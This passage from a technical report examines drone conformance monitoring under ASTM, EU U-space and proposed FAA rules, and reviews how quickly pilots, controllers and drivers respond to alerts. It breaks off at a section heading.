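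These limits apply to messages between providers. NASA's requirements for conformance monitoring set no deadline for telling the drone's own operator, who is best placed to correct the course. The ASTM standard does limit the time for telling an operator about a conflict with another operational intent, according to the FAA's evaluation matrix. The provider must send the notice to staff or to the operator's automation within a set number of seconds, 95 percent of the time. This limit covers the time until the provider sends the notice, not until someone reads it.

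### When recovery needs a new plan

A drone that can fly back into its original volumes needs no new permission. If it is late, those volumes may have closed, in which case its provider must find new ones and check them against every nearby flight while the time-out is running.

Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, simulated this situation with two providers managing 40 planned flights over a city. A sudden airspace restriction forced all 40 to replan. At the same time, wind or a late departure put one airborne drone out of conformance, and it had 60 seconds to recover before it had to declare a contingency. When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest 5 percent of conflict checks took nearly 30 seconds or more. A check that slow could use up half the drone's allowance, or almost all of it under NASA's 30-second time-out, before anyone had designed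 a route, accepted it and sent it to the drone.

The delay came from how providers keep their plans consistent. A provider has to prove to the shared directory that it checked the latest version of every relevant plan. If another provider files a nearby flight first, the check is out of date and the provider has to repeat it. Jessen's software made up to five attempts for each flight. Checks restart more often when operators file more flights at once.

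Jessen got the 30-second figure by running the whole system on one computer, with software written for the experiment, so it isn't a forecast for a real network. A faster program would finish sooner, but the protocol itself causes the restarts, so heavy traffic should slow other implementations too. The congestion mainly threatens recovery, which needs a conflict-free plan. A warning can go out without one because off-nominal volumes are allowed to overlap other flights. Jessen plans to test ways of coordinating the checks to suit urgent replanning.

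### What the automated tests cover

Providers can test much of this exchange automatically. In its guidance, the FAA tells providers of conflict detection and conformance monitoring to submit a report from an accepted test system. InterUSS, an open-source project for connecting service providers, publishes a detailed report from its tests of the ASTM standard.

The InterUSS tests check that the provider refuses to plan overlapping flights, including a pair that overlap only slightly. They also check that a flight can move from Accepted to Activated to Ended, and that the shared directory will not create a flight directly as Nonconforming or Contingent or move an ended flight into either state. Other tests cover whether providers share the correct volumes, answer requests for details in time, and notify operators of conflicts.

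The report covers departures in much less detail. In one test, a flight is declared nonconforming, and the report records a pass for that change. It lists as "not tested" whether the provider shared the correct state and volumes, whether a neighbour could adjust its own flight around the stray drone, and planning around a nonconforming or contingent flight whose provider has gone offline. The list of requirements includes none of the 25 for CMSA. A provider could therefore pass everything in the report without ever comparing a drone's position with its volume.

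Under the FAA's near-term approvals, other providers will also still see an Activated flight in its planned volumes if a drone strays. The ASTM standard allows only a provider that offers conformance monitoring for situational awareness (CMSA) to mark a flight as Nonconforming or Contingent, and the FAA's matrix lists this item as not applicable "since no CMSA".

### Who gets the notice and how they may use it

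The ASTM standard accepts a notice sent only to software, or by email. A safety case that assumes an attentive coordinator therefore has to show separately that such a person receives the message.

Lamprecht (2026), in *UTM Operational Intent Conflict Notification to Operators*, describes how a message can be lost between the provider's software and the operator's screen. Software at the drone company DroneUp detected conflicts between operational intents but could not show the results in the operator's interface. It used Slack, a workplace chat program, for improvised alerts. These were planning conflicts, but conformance alerts have to take the same path.

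Lamprecht proposed a separate notification service that would save each notice before confirming receipt, retry failed deliveries and track whether each notice arrived. A fault in this service would not delay the conflict check. Lamprecht acknowledges that the check could therefore succeed while the operator receives no notice, so the design also includes monitoring for failed notices.

Immediate avoidance is outside the standard's scope, so a provider cannot cite compliance as evidence that its system detects conflicts between drones in the air or reroutes them in time. In the worked example, two drones flying towards each other at 16 metres per second each get 96 metres closer in the three seconds before the first notice has to arrive, and a position that is two seconds old can be wrong by 32 metres. Data this late can help a neighbour leave the area, but it is a poor basis for deciding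 whether to turn left or right. ASTM leaves open the possibility that CMSA will support avoidance from the ground in future.

### Fewer false alerts at the price of delay

An operator can reduce false alerts with a persistence filter, which waits for several consecutive reports outside the boundary before raising an alert. Suppose position noise puts one report in a hundred outside the boundary while the drone is inside. With a report every second, an unfiltered monitor gives about 36 false alerts per flight hour. Requiring two consecutive reports cuts this to about one every three hours, and requiring three cuts it to about one every 280 hours. The third report arrives only two seconds after the first, so the filter seems to add little delay.

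The three-report filter delays the alert longer when the drone is barely outside its boundary, because noise may put half of its reports back inside. The monitor would then need 14 reports on average to get three in a row outside, compared with two for an unfiltered alert. The filter also does little against errors that last. If a satellite fix wrongly places the drone outside for ten seconds, the error will easily pass the three-report test and trigger a false alert.

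The other common method is to widen the threshold, so the drone can go some distance past the boundary before the system alerts the operator. The two methods perform differently depending on how fast the drone is leaving.

| Departure | Outward speed | Distance outside after a 3-second wait | Time to reach a 10-metre threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | 1 m/s | 3 m | 10 s |
| Strong gust | 4 m/s | 12 m | 2.5 s |
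| Wrong turn at full speed | 16 m/s | 48 m | 0.6 s |

Waiting a fixed time before alerting is harmless when a drone drifts slowly, but lets it travel far after a wrong turn. A distance threshold limits how far the drone goes before an alert, but can leave a slow drift unreported for a long time. An operator can combine the two by alerting when the drone has been outside for three seconds or is 10 metres beyond the boundary, whichever happens first. Apart from reporting delays, no steady departure in the table would then go further than 10 metres or last longer than three seconds without an alert.

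A monitor can also use more than the aircraft's position. In their work on air traffic control, Reynolds and Hansman treated conformance monitoring as comparing an aircraft's observed behaviour with the behaviour the monitor expects. For the clinic drone, the expected behaviour at 10:03 is straight flight at 16 metres per second. If it veers 30 degrees off course from the middle of a corridor with a 12-metre half-width, it will cross the boundary in 1.5 seconds. At 5 degrees, it will take 8.6 seconds, and a monitor that tracks the direction of flight could raise the alarm well before the crossing.

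Detecting a departure requires a good model of what the drone should be doing. A drone in a crosswind points partly into the wind, so a monitor that used only its heading would give false alerts even when the drone was on its route. On area-based flights such as the roof inspection, the monitor can check only whether the drone is inside the boundary. Other providers have the same limitation on every flight because they receive the volumes but not the planned path.

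Conformance monitoring with very loose thresholds can become a different service. Isaacson, Cheng and Witzberger (2022), in *National Campaign (NC)-1 Strategic Conflict Management Simulation (X4)*, report the limits that NASA and seven companies used for simulated air taxis. A taxi had to pass within 1,500 feet (457 metres) sideways and 250 feet (76 metres) vertically of its planned position, and within 60 seconds of the planned time. The monitor applied these limits only at landing sites and corridor entry and exit points.

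The participants disagreed about whether to monitor the whole path or check only at a few points, and they reached consensus only by wording the general rule to allow either. Checks at a few points suit traffic planning, which depends on aircraft arriving roughly when expected, but as a warning system they leave long periods unmonitored. An air taxi flying at 50 metres per second between points 10 kilometres apart would go unchecked for 200 seconds.

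An operator can use a different filter for each recipient. Its software can receive each change of state immediately and start a correction, while the flight coordinator sees only the departures that last or go far. Neighbouring providers cannot choose a filter, and receive a notice each time a nearby flight leaves its volume and each time it returns. The twenty drones in the earlier example, with 340 departures an hour, could send them 680 notices an hour.

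## What the rules require when a drone departs from its intent

ASTM describes how a provider reports a departure, but regulators decide whether monitoring and reporting are compulsory, who must receive an alert and how soon, and what the recipient must then do. The European Union has had a regulation covering these points since January 2023, although it contains little on what the recipient must do. The United States has a proposal that is past its deadline, and an interim approval process that does not include live warnings between providers.

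### Europe leaves the choice to each country

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* applies in U-space airspace, zones where a member state allows drones to fly only with the support of U-space services. Four services are mandatory in every zone. Network identification shares each drone's identity and position during the flight. Geo-awareness gives operators the current airspace restrictions. Flight authorisation approves an operational intent after checking it for conflicts. Traffic information covers other aircraft nearby.

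Conformance monitoring is not on the list, but Article 3 lets a member state add it, or a weather service, in a particular zone if an airspace risk assessment supports doing so.

In a zone without the service, providers still have most of the data they would need for monitoring. They receive drones' positions through network identification and exchange flight authorisations with each other, but no rule requires them to compare the two and report a mismatch. If the clinic drone drifts towards the roof inspection in such a zone, the inspection firm can see the drone approaching in its traffic information, but nobody has to tell the firm that the drone is off its plan.

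The risk assessment must consider the type, complexity and density of traffic, and the location, altitude and class of airspace. This is a reasonable basis for the decision, since a stray drone is more dangerous when other aircraft are close. But an operator working in several countries may have live monitoring in one and not in another.

### A second margin around the volume

In Europe, a drone can leave the volume its operator filed and still conform, provided it stays within the allowed "deviation thresholds". Article 10 of Regulation (EU) 2021/664 requires the provider to state these thresholds when it accepts a flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives the details in *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2022), which contains acceptable means of compliance and guidance. Neither is binding, but a provider that follows the accepted means can expect authorities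 to treat it as compliant.

Member states set the thresholds during the risk assessment because, according to EASA, a safe value depends on factors outside a provider's responsibility, such as traffic density and the acceptable level of safety. The provider then adds the thresholds to each flight's volumes before checking those volumes for conflicts.

Operators already allow for the flight's uncertainties when they draw the volumes, so the threshold adds a second margin. The clinic drone's corridor has a half-width of 9 metres. If a member state allowed another 5 metres on each side, then with the errors in the earlier example, the drone would spend about eight seconds per flight hour outside instead of three minutes, and would exit less than once an hour instead of 17 times. Other flights would lose a further four hectares of airspace along the four-kilometre route.

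EASA also recommends that providers record "over-conformance", where a threshold may be too wide and waste capacity. The ASTM procedure for aggregate conformance has no equivalent. The category is meant to identify thresholds that the state has set too wide, but a record of drones that never come near their limits would also reveal operators' volumes that are too large.

### Five seconds, or 5 percent of the time

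Where a member state requires monitoring, Article 13 obliges the provider to alert the operator when a flight exceeds its thresholds or breaks the zone's other conditions. In the method EASA accepts, the provider first matches the drone to a flight authorisation, then checks that the operator has activated it, and then compares the drone's position with the thresholds. A drone that takes off without an authorisation, or keeps flying after its authorisation has expired, is nonconforming wherever it is.

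In 99 percent of cases, the provider should alert the operator within five seconds of detecting the departure. NASA's specification had no deadline for this alert. At 16 metres per second, the clinic drone can cover 80 metres in five seconds, in addition to the distance it flies before a position report reveals the departure.

Another of EASA's accepted means makes it unclear when the five seconds begin. The provider should "confirm the non-conformance" when the drone has been outside its volume and thresholds for more than 5 percent of the time, "as validated over time". EASA does not define the period over which the 5 percent is measured. If the provider counts from take-off, confirmation takes longer the longer the drone has stayed within its limits. A drone that leaves for good three minutes into its flight would pass 5 percent after about nine and a half seconds. If the alert takes five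 more seconds, the drone could be 230 metres away. A drone that leaves after an hour would take more than three minutes to pass 5 percent.

A provider can avoid this by sending an alert at the first exit and keeping the 5 percent test for its records. Alerting at the first exit also fits Article 13 better, because it requires an alert when a flight violates its thresholds and makes no allowance for time spent outside. EASA probably took the figure from ASTM's 95 percent rule, which was never meant to trigger a live alert. Still, two certified providers could read the clause differently and so alert their customers in the same zone at different times.

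EASA also allows, but does not require, a preliminary alert as the drone nears the edge of its volume, so an operator that wants one should ask its provider for it.

### What each recipient must do

Article 13 also requires the provider to alert nearby drone operators, other providers in the same airspace and the relevant air traffic services units, "which shall acknowledge the alert". This could mean that all three groups must acknowledge the alert or that only the air traffic services units must, though the first reading seems more natural. Either way, the operator of the stray drone, who is best placed to end the departure, does not have to acknowledge anything. The article does not prohibit automated acknowledgements, so receiving one does not show that a person has read the alert.

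| Recipient | Time limit for the alert | Acknowledgement | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of the stray drone | 5 seconds from detection, 99% of the time | Not required | Keep to the authorisation or request a new one |
| Nearby drone operators | None in Article 13; 5 seconds for traffic information, 99% of the time | Required | Avoid any collision hazard, under the article on traffic information |
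| Other service providers | None in Article 13 | Required | Pass relevant information to the operators concerned, according to EASA's guidance |
| Air traffic services units | None in Article 13 | Required | Nothing further in Article 13 |

None of the actions in the last column has a deadline. The duty of the stray drone's operator does not depend on the alert, because Article 6 requires operators to stay within their thresholds throughout the flight and to request a new authorisation if they cannot. A flight coordinator who reads the alert after two minutes has already broken that rule by letting the drone stray, but has missed no deadline for responding.

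Article 11 requires an operator that receives traffic information to "take the relevant action to avoid any collision hazard". EASA advises providers to include the deviation in that information, so the article also covers the warning. The inspection firm, as a nearby operator, therefore has an explicit duty to act on a message about the clinic drone, while the clinic's operator has no matching duty to act on its own alert.

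EASA justifies the five-second limit by "the timely reaction of UAS operators" but does not define "timely". Article 6 requires every operator to have contingency procedures and to make them available to its provider. If those procedures stated how soon a person would respond, the provider and the authority would at least have a figure to check.

If a drone operator does not react to an alert, its provider has few options. According to EASA, neither providers nor air traffic controllers may give a drone operator instructions such as "climb" or "hold" in U-space. The provider can repeat the alert and warn others. It can also keep flights on the ground, because EASA expects it to check for nonconforming drones nearby before it activates a flight. If the roof inspection had been due to start at 10:03:10, while the clinic drone was astray, the inspection drone's provider should have delayed the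 flight. This protection does not depend on anyone reading a message, but it does not help drones already in the air.

EASA limits the duty to alert air traffic control to departures likely to threaten crewed aircraft in controlled airspace. Such a departure occurs when a drone leaves the U-space zone or enters a part of it that controllers are closing to make room for other traffic. Controllers need not be told if the clinic drone drifts 60 metres within the zone, but they should be if it drifts into a section they have just closed for an ambulance helicopter.

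The helicopter's pilot would then depend on the controller for the warning. In its guidance, EASA lists "other air traffic" among the recipients of a conformance alert, but also notes that providers don't send traffic information directly to the operators of crewed aircraft. Where no controller is responsible for the airspace, the European rules provide no obvious way for the alert to reach a pilot.

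### One zone in service

These provisions have had very little use. According to FLARM's *EASA proposes U-space Light*, three and a half years after the regulation took effect the European Union had only one U-space area, a limited one, and a handful of certified providers. FLARM sells collision-warning equipment and has criticised the design of U-space since 2021, so it has an interest in the system's failure, but its count is specific enough that an error would be easy to expose.

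The Global UTM Association, an industry body, offers several explanations in Autonomy Global's *Accelerating U-Space Implementation*. It says national authorities and air traffic control units are unfamiliar with drone operations and make overly cautious decisions. EASA's workload is growing faster than its staff, and it certifies one provider at a time. Certification is also demanding because an applicant must show it can deliver all four mandatory services. The authority for each new zone may then want to check that the provider meets local requirements.

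EASA has responded by proposing to relax the rules. Its 2026 proposal, quoted in Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category*, would let member states start with a subset of the mandatory services where traffic is too thin to require strategic deconfliction. FLARM, which welcomes the change, says the flight authorisation service would no longer be compulsory in such airspace.

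Without flight authorisations, a provider applying Article 13 could still check whether a drone obeys the zone's general restrictions, but there would be no approved volume for the drone to leave. That is tolerable while drones rarely meet. Once traffic grows, a country that started without flight authorisation would have to introduce it and monitoring together, probably with operators who have never had to define a flight volume.

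### The US proposal misses its deadline

The FAA (2025) published its proposal on 7 August 2025. Part 108 would cover flights beyond visual line of sight, and Part 146 would cover the companies that supply data services to those flights. Congress had given the agency four months from the passage of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 to propose a rule, so the proposal was nearly 11 months late. The agency then had 16 months from the proposal's publication to finish the rule. The proposal received more than 3,000 comments, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026).

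The second deadline, 7 December 2026, has also passed. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported the next morning that the final version was still with the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews federal rules, where it had been since 10 July. The rest of this section therefore describes a proposal, and the final text may differ.

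Under the proposal, service providers would need FAA certification. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* explains that they would be classed as air agencies, the category that includes flight schools. Their work would include strategic deconfliction and conformance monitoring.

An operator would not have to buy these services. The NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation, notes that operators could supply their own by going through the same approval process. Under the European regulation, an operator that serves itself counts as a provider and needs a provider's certificate. In both systems, the company whose drone has strayed may also run the software that has to warn others nearby. That company has a commercial reason to delay reporting its own failures, so certification needs to cover how it handles its own drones' departures from intent as well as whether its software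 works.

FLYING reports that the proposal also sorts flights into five categories by the population density below, with stricter limits in each denser category and a ban on flights over large open-air gatherings. CSIS objected to using population density as a guide to encounters between aircraft. The European risk assessment avoids that problem by using traffic density directly.

The FAA describes its proposal as performance-based, meaning the regulator sets the required result and usually leaves the method to technical standards. If the agency accepts the ASTM standard for live monitoring, the final rule or the operator's procedures would still have to set a time limit for the person who receives an alert.

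### How the FAA approves providers today

Until Part 146 takes effect, providers can use the FAA's near-term approval process. The applicant fills in a matrix showing how its service meets each requirement of a published standard. According to the FAA's *USS NTAP Service Evaluation Matrix Template*, an office called AUS-440 checks the information against the standard and recommends approval or further review. If the applicant proposes its own way of complying, AUS-440 brings in other parts of the agency. If the applicant combines several standards, AUS-440 checks that the combination achieves the required performance.

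Applicants may support their case with simulations, flight tests or both. Reviewers do not expect detailed test results beyond the required automated test report. If that report resembles the one from InterUSS, it is weak evidence about departures from intent.

The weakness matters less for now because these approvals exclude CMSA. Today's process therefore requires only aggregate monitoring, with notices sent only to the operator. It does not require a live alert to the neighbours, so it sets no response time for them. If the FAA begins certifying live monitoring under Part 146, it will need tests in which a simulated drone leaves its volume and examiners check who receives the alert and when.

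### What companies and pilots want

Service providers strongly support certification. In Unmanned Airspace's *The FAA’s BVLOS NPRM*, Amit Ganjoo of the traffic management company ANRA calls Part 146 "the missing regulatory link for UTM" and says it would make providers accountable for conflict detection and conformance monitoring. These companies would sell the services that the rule encourages, which partly explains their support. But accountability would also be a change for them, because the FAA can revoke a certificate.

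Pilots' associations are more worried about aircraft outside the system. The proposal would sometimes require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to drones. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, for Class B and C airspace, and for the most densely populated areas. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) wants to keep the existing rules, which give priority to less manoeuvrable aircraft. It also wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. The FAA reopened comments on these provisions in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

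AOPA has the stronger argument on monitoring. A crop-sprayer pilot without a transmitter would have to give way to a small drone that is hard to see, and a conformance alert would not help either of them.

*AUVSI Issues Initial Analysis of FAA's Part 108 BVLOS NPRM*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that the drone companies' trade association, AUVSI, supports the new roles of operations supervisor and flight coordinator, which make named people responsible for flights, because they strengthen accountability. But industry groups and many operators oppose the emphasis on simplified controls, according to a summary of the comments by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). With these controls, a coordinator would give high-level commands through an automated system rather than fly the drone directly.

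Because of that restriction, a coordinator alerted that the clinic drone has left its corridor might be able to order it to return or land, but not steer it back by hand. The coordinator would need to know which commands still work after each kind of failure, and the operator would need to have designed a suitable command in advance. The FAA's *Fact Sheet BVLOS* partly addresses this, since operators would need procedures for when they lose communication with the drone and no command can reach it.

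The fact sheet gives no fixed number of drones per person, and the FAA would judge proposals to fly several at once case by case. That is better than a single ratio, because the number of drones is a poor measure of a coordinator's workload. In the earlier example, twenty drones in corridors with a half-width of 15 metres would together stray outside their corridors about eight times an hour, while one drone in a 9-metre corridor would stray 17 times. An operator that wants one coordinator to oversee twenty drones should therefore have to state how many alerts it expects and how quickly that person can handle each one.

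## How long an attentive person takes to respond to an alert

The European rules set no deadline for acting on a departure alert, so an operator has to estimate how long its flight coordinator will take. Researchers have timed people doing comparable work as airline pilots, air traffic controllers, remote pilots and drivers of automated cars. Their average response times range from under a second to about 20 seconds, partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers start and stop timing at different points. Most of these people were at their posts and knew they might have to act. Long watches, needless alerts and heavy workload can slow people further.

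### From the alert to the first action

When the clinic drone leaves its corridor, the flight coordinator has to notice the alert, understand it, decide what to do and act. The coordinator can order a return, order a landing or wait for the drone to drift back.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar sequence when an automated car signals the driver to take over. The driver perceives the signal, works out what it means, chooses a response, puts hands and feet back on the controls, and then steers or brakes. Researchers have measured response time to different points in this sequence, such as when the driver's eyes return to the road or when the hands reach the wheel. The same driver can therefore have a shorter response time in one study than in another.

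Some responses need two people. *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* divides the delay in air traffic control into the controller's time to issue an instruction, the pilot's time to begin the manoeuvre, and the time from the instruction until the aircraft completes the manoeuvre. The last two overlap, so adding all three would count the pilot's response twice. On the clinic flight, the coordinator does the controller's part and the drone's software replaces the pilot, so the only human delay is the coordinator's.

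Response time runs from the start of the alert to the person's first relevant action. It excludes the time the monitor takes to detect the deviation and the time the command takes to reach the drone.

### Why slow responses matter more than the average

Most responses are fairly short but a few are very long, because being quick saves a coordinator a second or two at most, while a confusing display or a glance at the wrong screen can add half a minute. The average response time is a poor guide to the long responses, which are the most likely to end in a collision.

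Two coordinators with the same average response time can differ widely in how often they respond too late. Suppose both average 10 seconds, with standard deviations of 3 seconds for one and 8 seconds for the other, and their times follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed distribution with a long tail of slow responses. The steadier coordinator takes more than 20 seconds on about 0.6 percent of alerts, and the more variable one on about 9 percent. If a stray drone would reach a neighbour's airspace in 20 seconds, the variable coordinator is too late fifteen times as often. That coordinator also has the faster median, 7.8 seconds against 9.6, so an operator that compared medians would choose the coordinator who is late more often.

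People who never respond distort the average in another way. They have no response time, so they drop out of the calculation. If q is the share of alerts that get no response, and F(t) is the share of actual responses that come within t seconds, the share of alerts still unanswered after t seconds is

q + (1 − q) × (1 − F(t))

If both coordinators miss 5 percent of alerts altogether, the steadier one leaves 5.6 percent unanswered after 20 seconds and the more variable one leaves 13.6 percent. Training that halved every response time would help the more variable coordinator a good deal, but it could not bring either below 5 percent.

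### Airline pilots and the five-second assumption

Large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders. It first gives a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilot to look for the other aircraft and prepare to act. If the risk of collision grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend".

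TCAS chooses its instruction assuming that the pilot will begin to respond after five seconds. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the software first projects a climb and a descent, each with a five-second delay followed by constant acceleration, and picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance from the other aircraft. It then projects several instructions in that direction and picks the weakest one that gives enough separation. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) gives an example in which the aircraft must pass at least 400 feet (122 metres) apart vertically.

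Picking the weakest sufficient instruction keeps the manoeuvre small but leaves little margin if the pilot responds slowly. A climb advisory requires a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet a second. A pilot who starts five seconds later than the software assumed, but otherwise responds perfectly, loses 125 feet of separation, almost a third of the minimum in that example.

ICAO expects pilots to respond within five seconds of a first advisory and within 2.5 seconds of any later one, according to *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020). Recorded flights show that many do not. MIT Lincoln Laboratory recorded 1,725 resolution advisories around Boston between June 2005 and January 2006. Its analysts counted a pilot as having responded once the aircraft's vertical speed had changed by at least 400 feet per minute. After climb advisories, only 13 percent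 of pilots responded within five seconds and reached the required 1,500 feet per minute. Another 63 percent maneuvered in the right direction but later or more gently than TCAS was designed for, and 24 percent maneuvered in the opposite direction.

#### Pilots who do not respond

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), written for EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, Michalski and Drozdowski examined 1,176 first advisories in 12 months of radar data. They checked each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react and three for the aircraft to change speed. Pilots followed 55 percent of the 894 advisories to climb, descend or level off. They responded too weakly to 31 percent and showed no measurable response to 9 percent. They responded to the rest too strongly or in the wrong direction.

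Pilots failed to respond to 2 percent of advisories to level off, but to 23 percent of those to climb or descend. TCAS typically gives a level-off advisory to a pilot who is climbing or descending fast and already plans to level off, but an advisory to climb or descend can completely disrupt the pilot's plan. Of the 38 pilots who were in level flight when told to climb or descend, 24 did not respond.

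In the European data, 41 pilots had not responded to a climb or descend advisory after eight seconds and still had the advisory in force at twelve. By then, only one had begun to move in the right direction, four had moved in the wrong one, and most had still done nothing. This matters when modelling a flight coordinator, because a single smooth curve with a long tail treats every missing response as one that will come eventually.

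Aveneau, Drévillon and Raynaud (2010), in *Performance and safety Aspects of Short-term Conflict Alert*, found a similar split in an earlier EUROCONTROL study of 180 incidents. When only TCAS had alerted, pilots did not react to 19 percent of resolution advisories. When they did react, they took about five seconds on average, as assumed. A designer who looked only at that average would conclude that the assumption was sound, because the average excludes the advisories that pilots did not react to.

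#### What counts as a response

Published compliance rates depend heavily on the definition of a response. Michalski and Drozdowski also applied a stricter method, which required the aircraft to reach the full vertical speed within eight seconds, and compliance fell from 55 to 38 percent. But an aircraft in level flight needs 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute at the expected acceleration, so even a pilot who started at exactly five seconds would reach that speed at 8.1 seconds and narrowly miss the limit.

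Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, applied a looser definition to 80,955 US encounters, counting a pilot as having responded if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. An earlier US study with a similar definition found that pilots complied with 59 percent of descend advisories and 41 percent of climb advisories, compared with 13 percent of climb advisories under the strict Boston test.

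None of these radar studies can time the pilot's response precisely. European radar data update every four seconds, and most of the US radars that Londner and Moss used update every 4.6 seconds, which is nearly as long as the pilot's delay. Londner and Moss therefore left response delay out of their model and focused on which encounters were likely to get a response. Their simulations indicated that models that assume the same pilot behaviour in every encounter may underestimate collision risk.

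Ignoring an advisory can also be reasonable. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51 percent of US advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, and another 12 percent came during approaches to parallel runways. A pilot who can see the other aircraft may know that no manoeuvre is needed. The flight coordinator cannot look out of a window to check, but a coordinator who has watched many drones drift back into their corridors has a similar reason to wait.

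Response time also doesn't show whether a response was correct. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, TCAS told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb just as an air traffic controller was telling them to descend. They followed the controller, while the crew of a cargo aircraft followed their own TCAS instruction to descend, and 71 people died in the collision. A study that recorded only the time of first action would have counted both crews as having responded. Investigators recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS instructions unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

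### Controllers who have to find the solution

A short-term conflict alert resembles a departure alert more closely than a TCAS instruction does. Software on the ground warns the controller that two aircraft are closer than the required minimum distance, or soon will be. The controller has to work out which aircraft to move and where.

In the incidents that Aveneau and colleagues studied, controllers did not react to 14 percent of these alerts. When they did, they gave their first instruction about 10 seconds after the alert on average. They often gave instructions to both aircraft, about 10 seconds apart. Pilots followed nearly all the instructions but took around 10 seconds to begin manoeuvring. Special wording for urgent instructions changed this delay by only about three seconds.

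The average response time for controllers slightly understates how long they take when they learn of a conflict from the alert, because it includes a small proportion of cases where the controller had already given an instruction. Other instructions came well after the alert. However, the incidents came mostly from official reports and so were more serious than usual, which may exaggerate how often controllers fail to react.

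These ordinary delays can use up most or all of the warning. On average, the alert came 26 seconds before aircraft lost their required separation in cruising airspace and 20 seconds before they lost it near airports. If the controller and the pilot each take 10 seconds, about six seconds remain in cruising airspace and none near airports. These are rough estimates because the averages cover different cases, and aircraft that lose separation do not necessarily collide.

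Controllers can still be slow to respond when software proposes a solution. In the early 1990s, the FAA reported a simulation in which software displayed a text message suggesting how to resolve each predicted conflict. Controllers took an average of 18 seconds, with a standard deviation of 8.6 seconds, to notice the message, read it, understand it and judge the solution acceptable. This did not include the time needed to give the instruction to a pilot.

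If those times follow a lognormal distribution, the median is about 16 seconds and one response in twenty takes longer than 34 seconds. About one in eleven takes longer than 30 seconds, which was the time-out in NASA's specification for drones that leave their volumes. So an attentive person could still be considering the alert when the provider's software stops waiting for a recovery.

The controller took 18 seconds here, compared with five seconds for a pilot in the cockpit, largely because the controller had to check the manoeuvre before acting. A pilot is supposed to obey a resolution advisory immediately, without checking whether TCAS has found the best manoeuvre. A drone operator that adds a suggested command to its departure alerts would have to decide whether its coordinators should obey the command immediately or check it first, and train them accordingly.

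### Remote pilots using traffic displays

Much like a flight coordinator, a remote pilot with detect-and-avoid equipment sees other traffic only as symbols on a screen. NASA ran a series of simulations to find out what that screen should show. One research question that Shively and Fern (2016) listed in a briefing to an FAA advisory subcommittee was how much of the time available to avoid another aircraft the pilot would spend detecting the conflict and deciding what to do. Designers need that figure to determine how early the equipment must alert the pilot.

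Fern, Rorie and colleagues compared four displays in *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Each display gave basic or advanced traffic information, either on a separate screen or combined with the pilot's other displays. The researchers divided the interaction between pilot and equipment into eight stages to time several intervals within each response. Overall response times were shorter with the advanced displays.

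Faster responses are useful only if they keep the aircraft apart, which other NASA simulations also measured. Pilots stayed clear of traffic more often when it was displayed on the main map directly in front of them, and when the alert came earlier. Display bands marking the manoeuvres to avoid made the remaining losses of separation shorter and less severe. These results suggest that a coordinator who receives an alert on the map, beside the drone and its corridor, will do better than one who has to open a message and search for the drone.

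Differences between the tasks affect the absolute times. In some of NASA's simulations, military pilots with an average of 1,100 hours of drone flying asked a controller to approve each avoidance manoeuvre. The clinic's coordinator may have much less flying experience, but would not need a controller's approval in most UTM airspace. However, if the drone cannot return to its original volumes, the coordinator may have to wait while the provider checks a new plan for conflicts.

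Monk, Fern and colleagues (2018) explain in *Utility of Visual and Auditory Warning Alerting for Traffic Avoidance* that the two highest levels of detect-and-avoid alert, caution and warning, also indicate how soon the pilot must act. The states in the ASTM standard lack this information. A Nonconforming drone could be two seconds from a neighbour's airspace, while a Contingent one could be landing safely in an empty field. An operator has to calculate urgency separately if it wants its coordinator to know which alert to handle first.

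### Drivers taking over from automated cars

Drivers provide the largest body of data. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in which a car drove itself until it signalled the driver to take over, or until something on the road forced the driver to do so. Response time was the time from that signal or event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies had 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators, and only five studies used a real car.

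Zhang and colleagues took 520 average times from these studies, one for each group of drivers in each set of conditions. The averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

That standard deviation describes differences between group averages, which hide the slowest people, so it is unsuitable for estimating how late an individual driver might be. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that individual times could have been much longer and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The figure of 2.72 seconds also doesn't account for drivers who never take over, because they have no take-over time.

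Response times vary more in conditions where the average is longer. Across 397 of the 520 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. They describe an experiment by de Winter and colleagues in which drivers braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. At the other extreme, Politis and colleagues gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and the drivers responded after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Allowing two seconds more than the average would be enough for nearly everyone in the stop-sign experiment, but too little for a large share of the drivers given the countdown.

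#### People use the time they have

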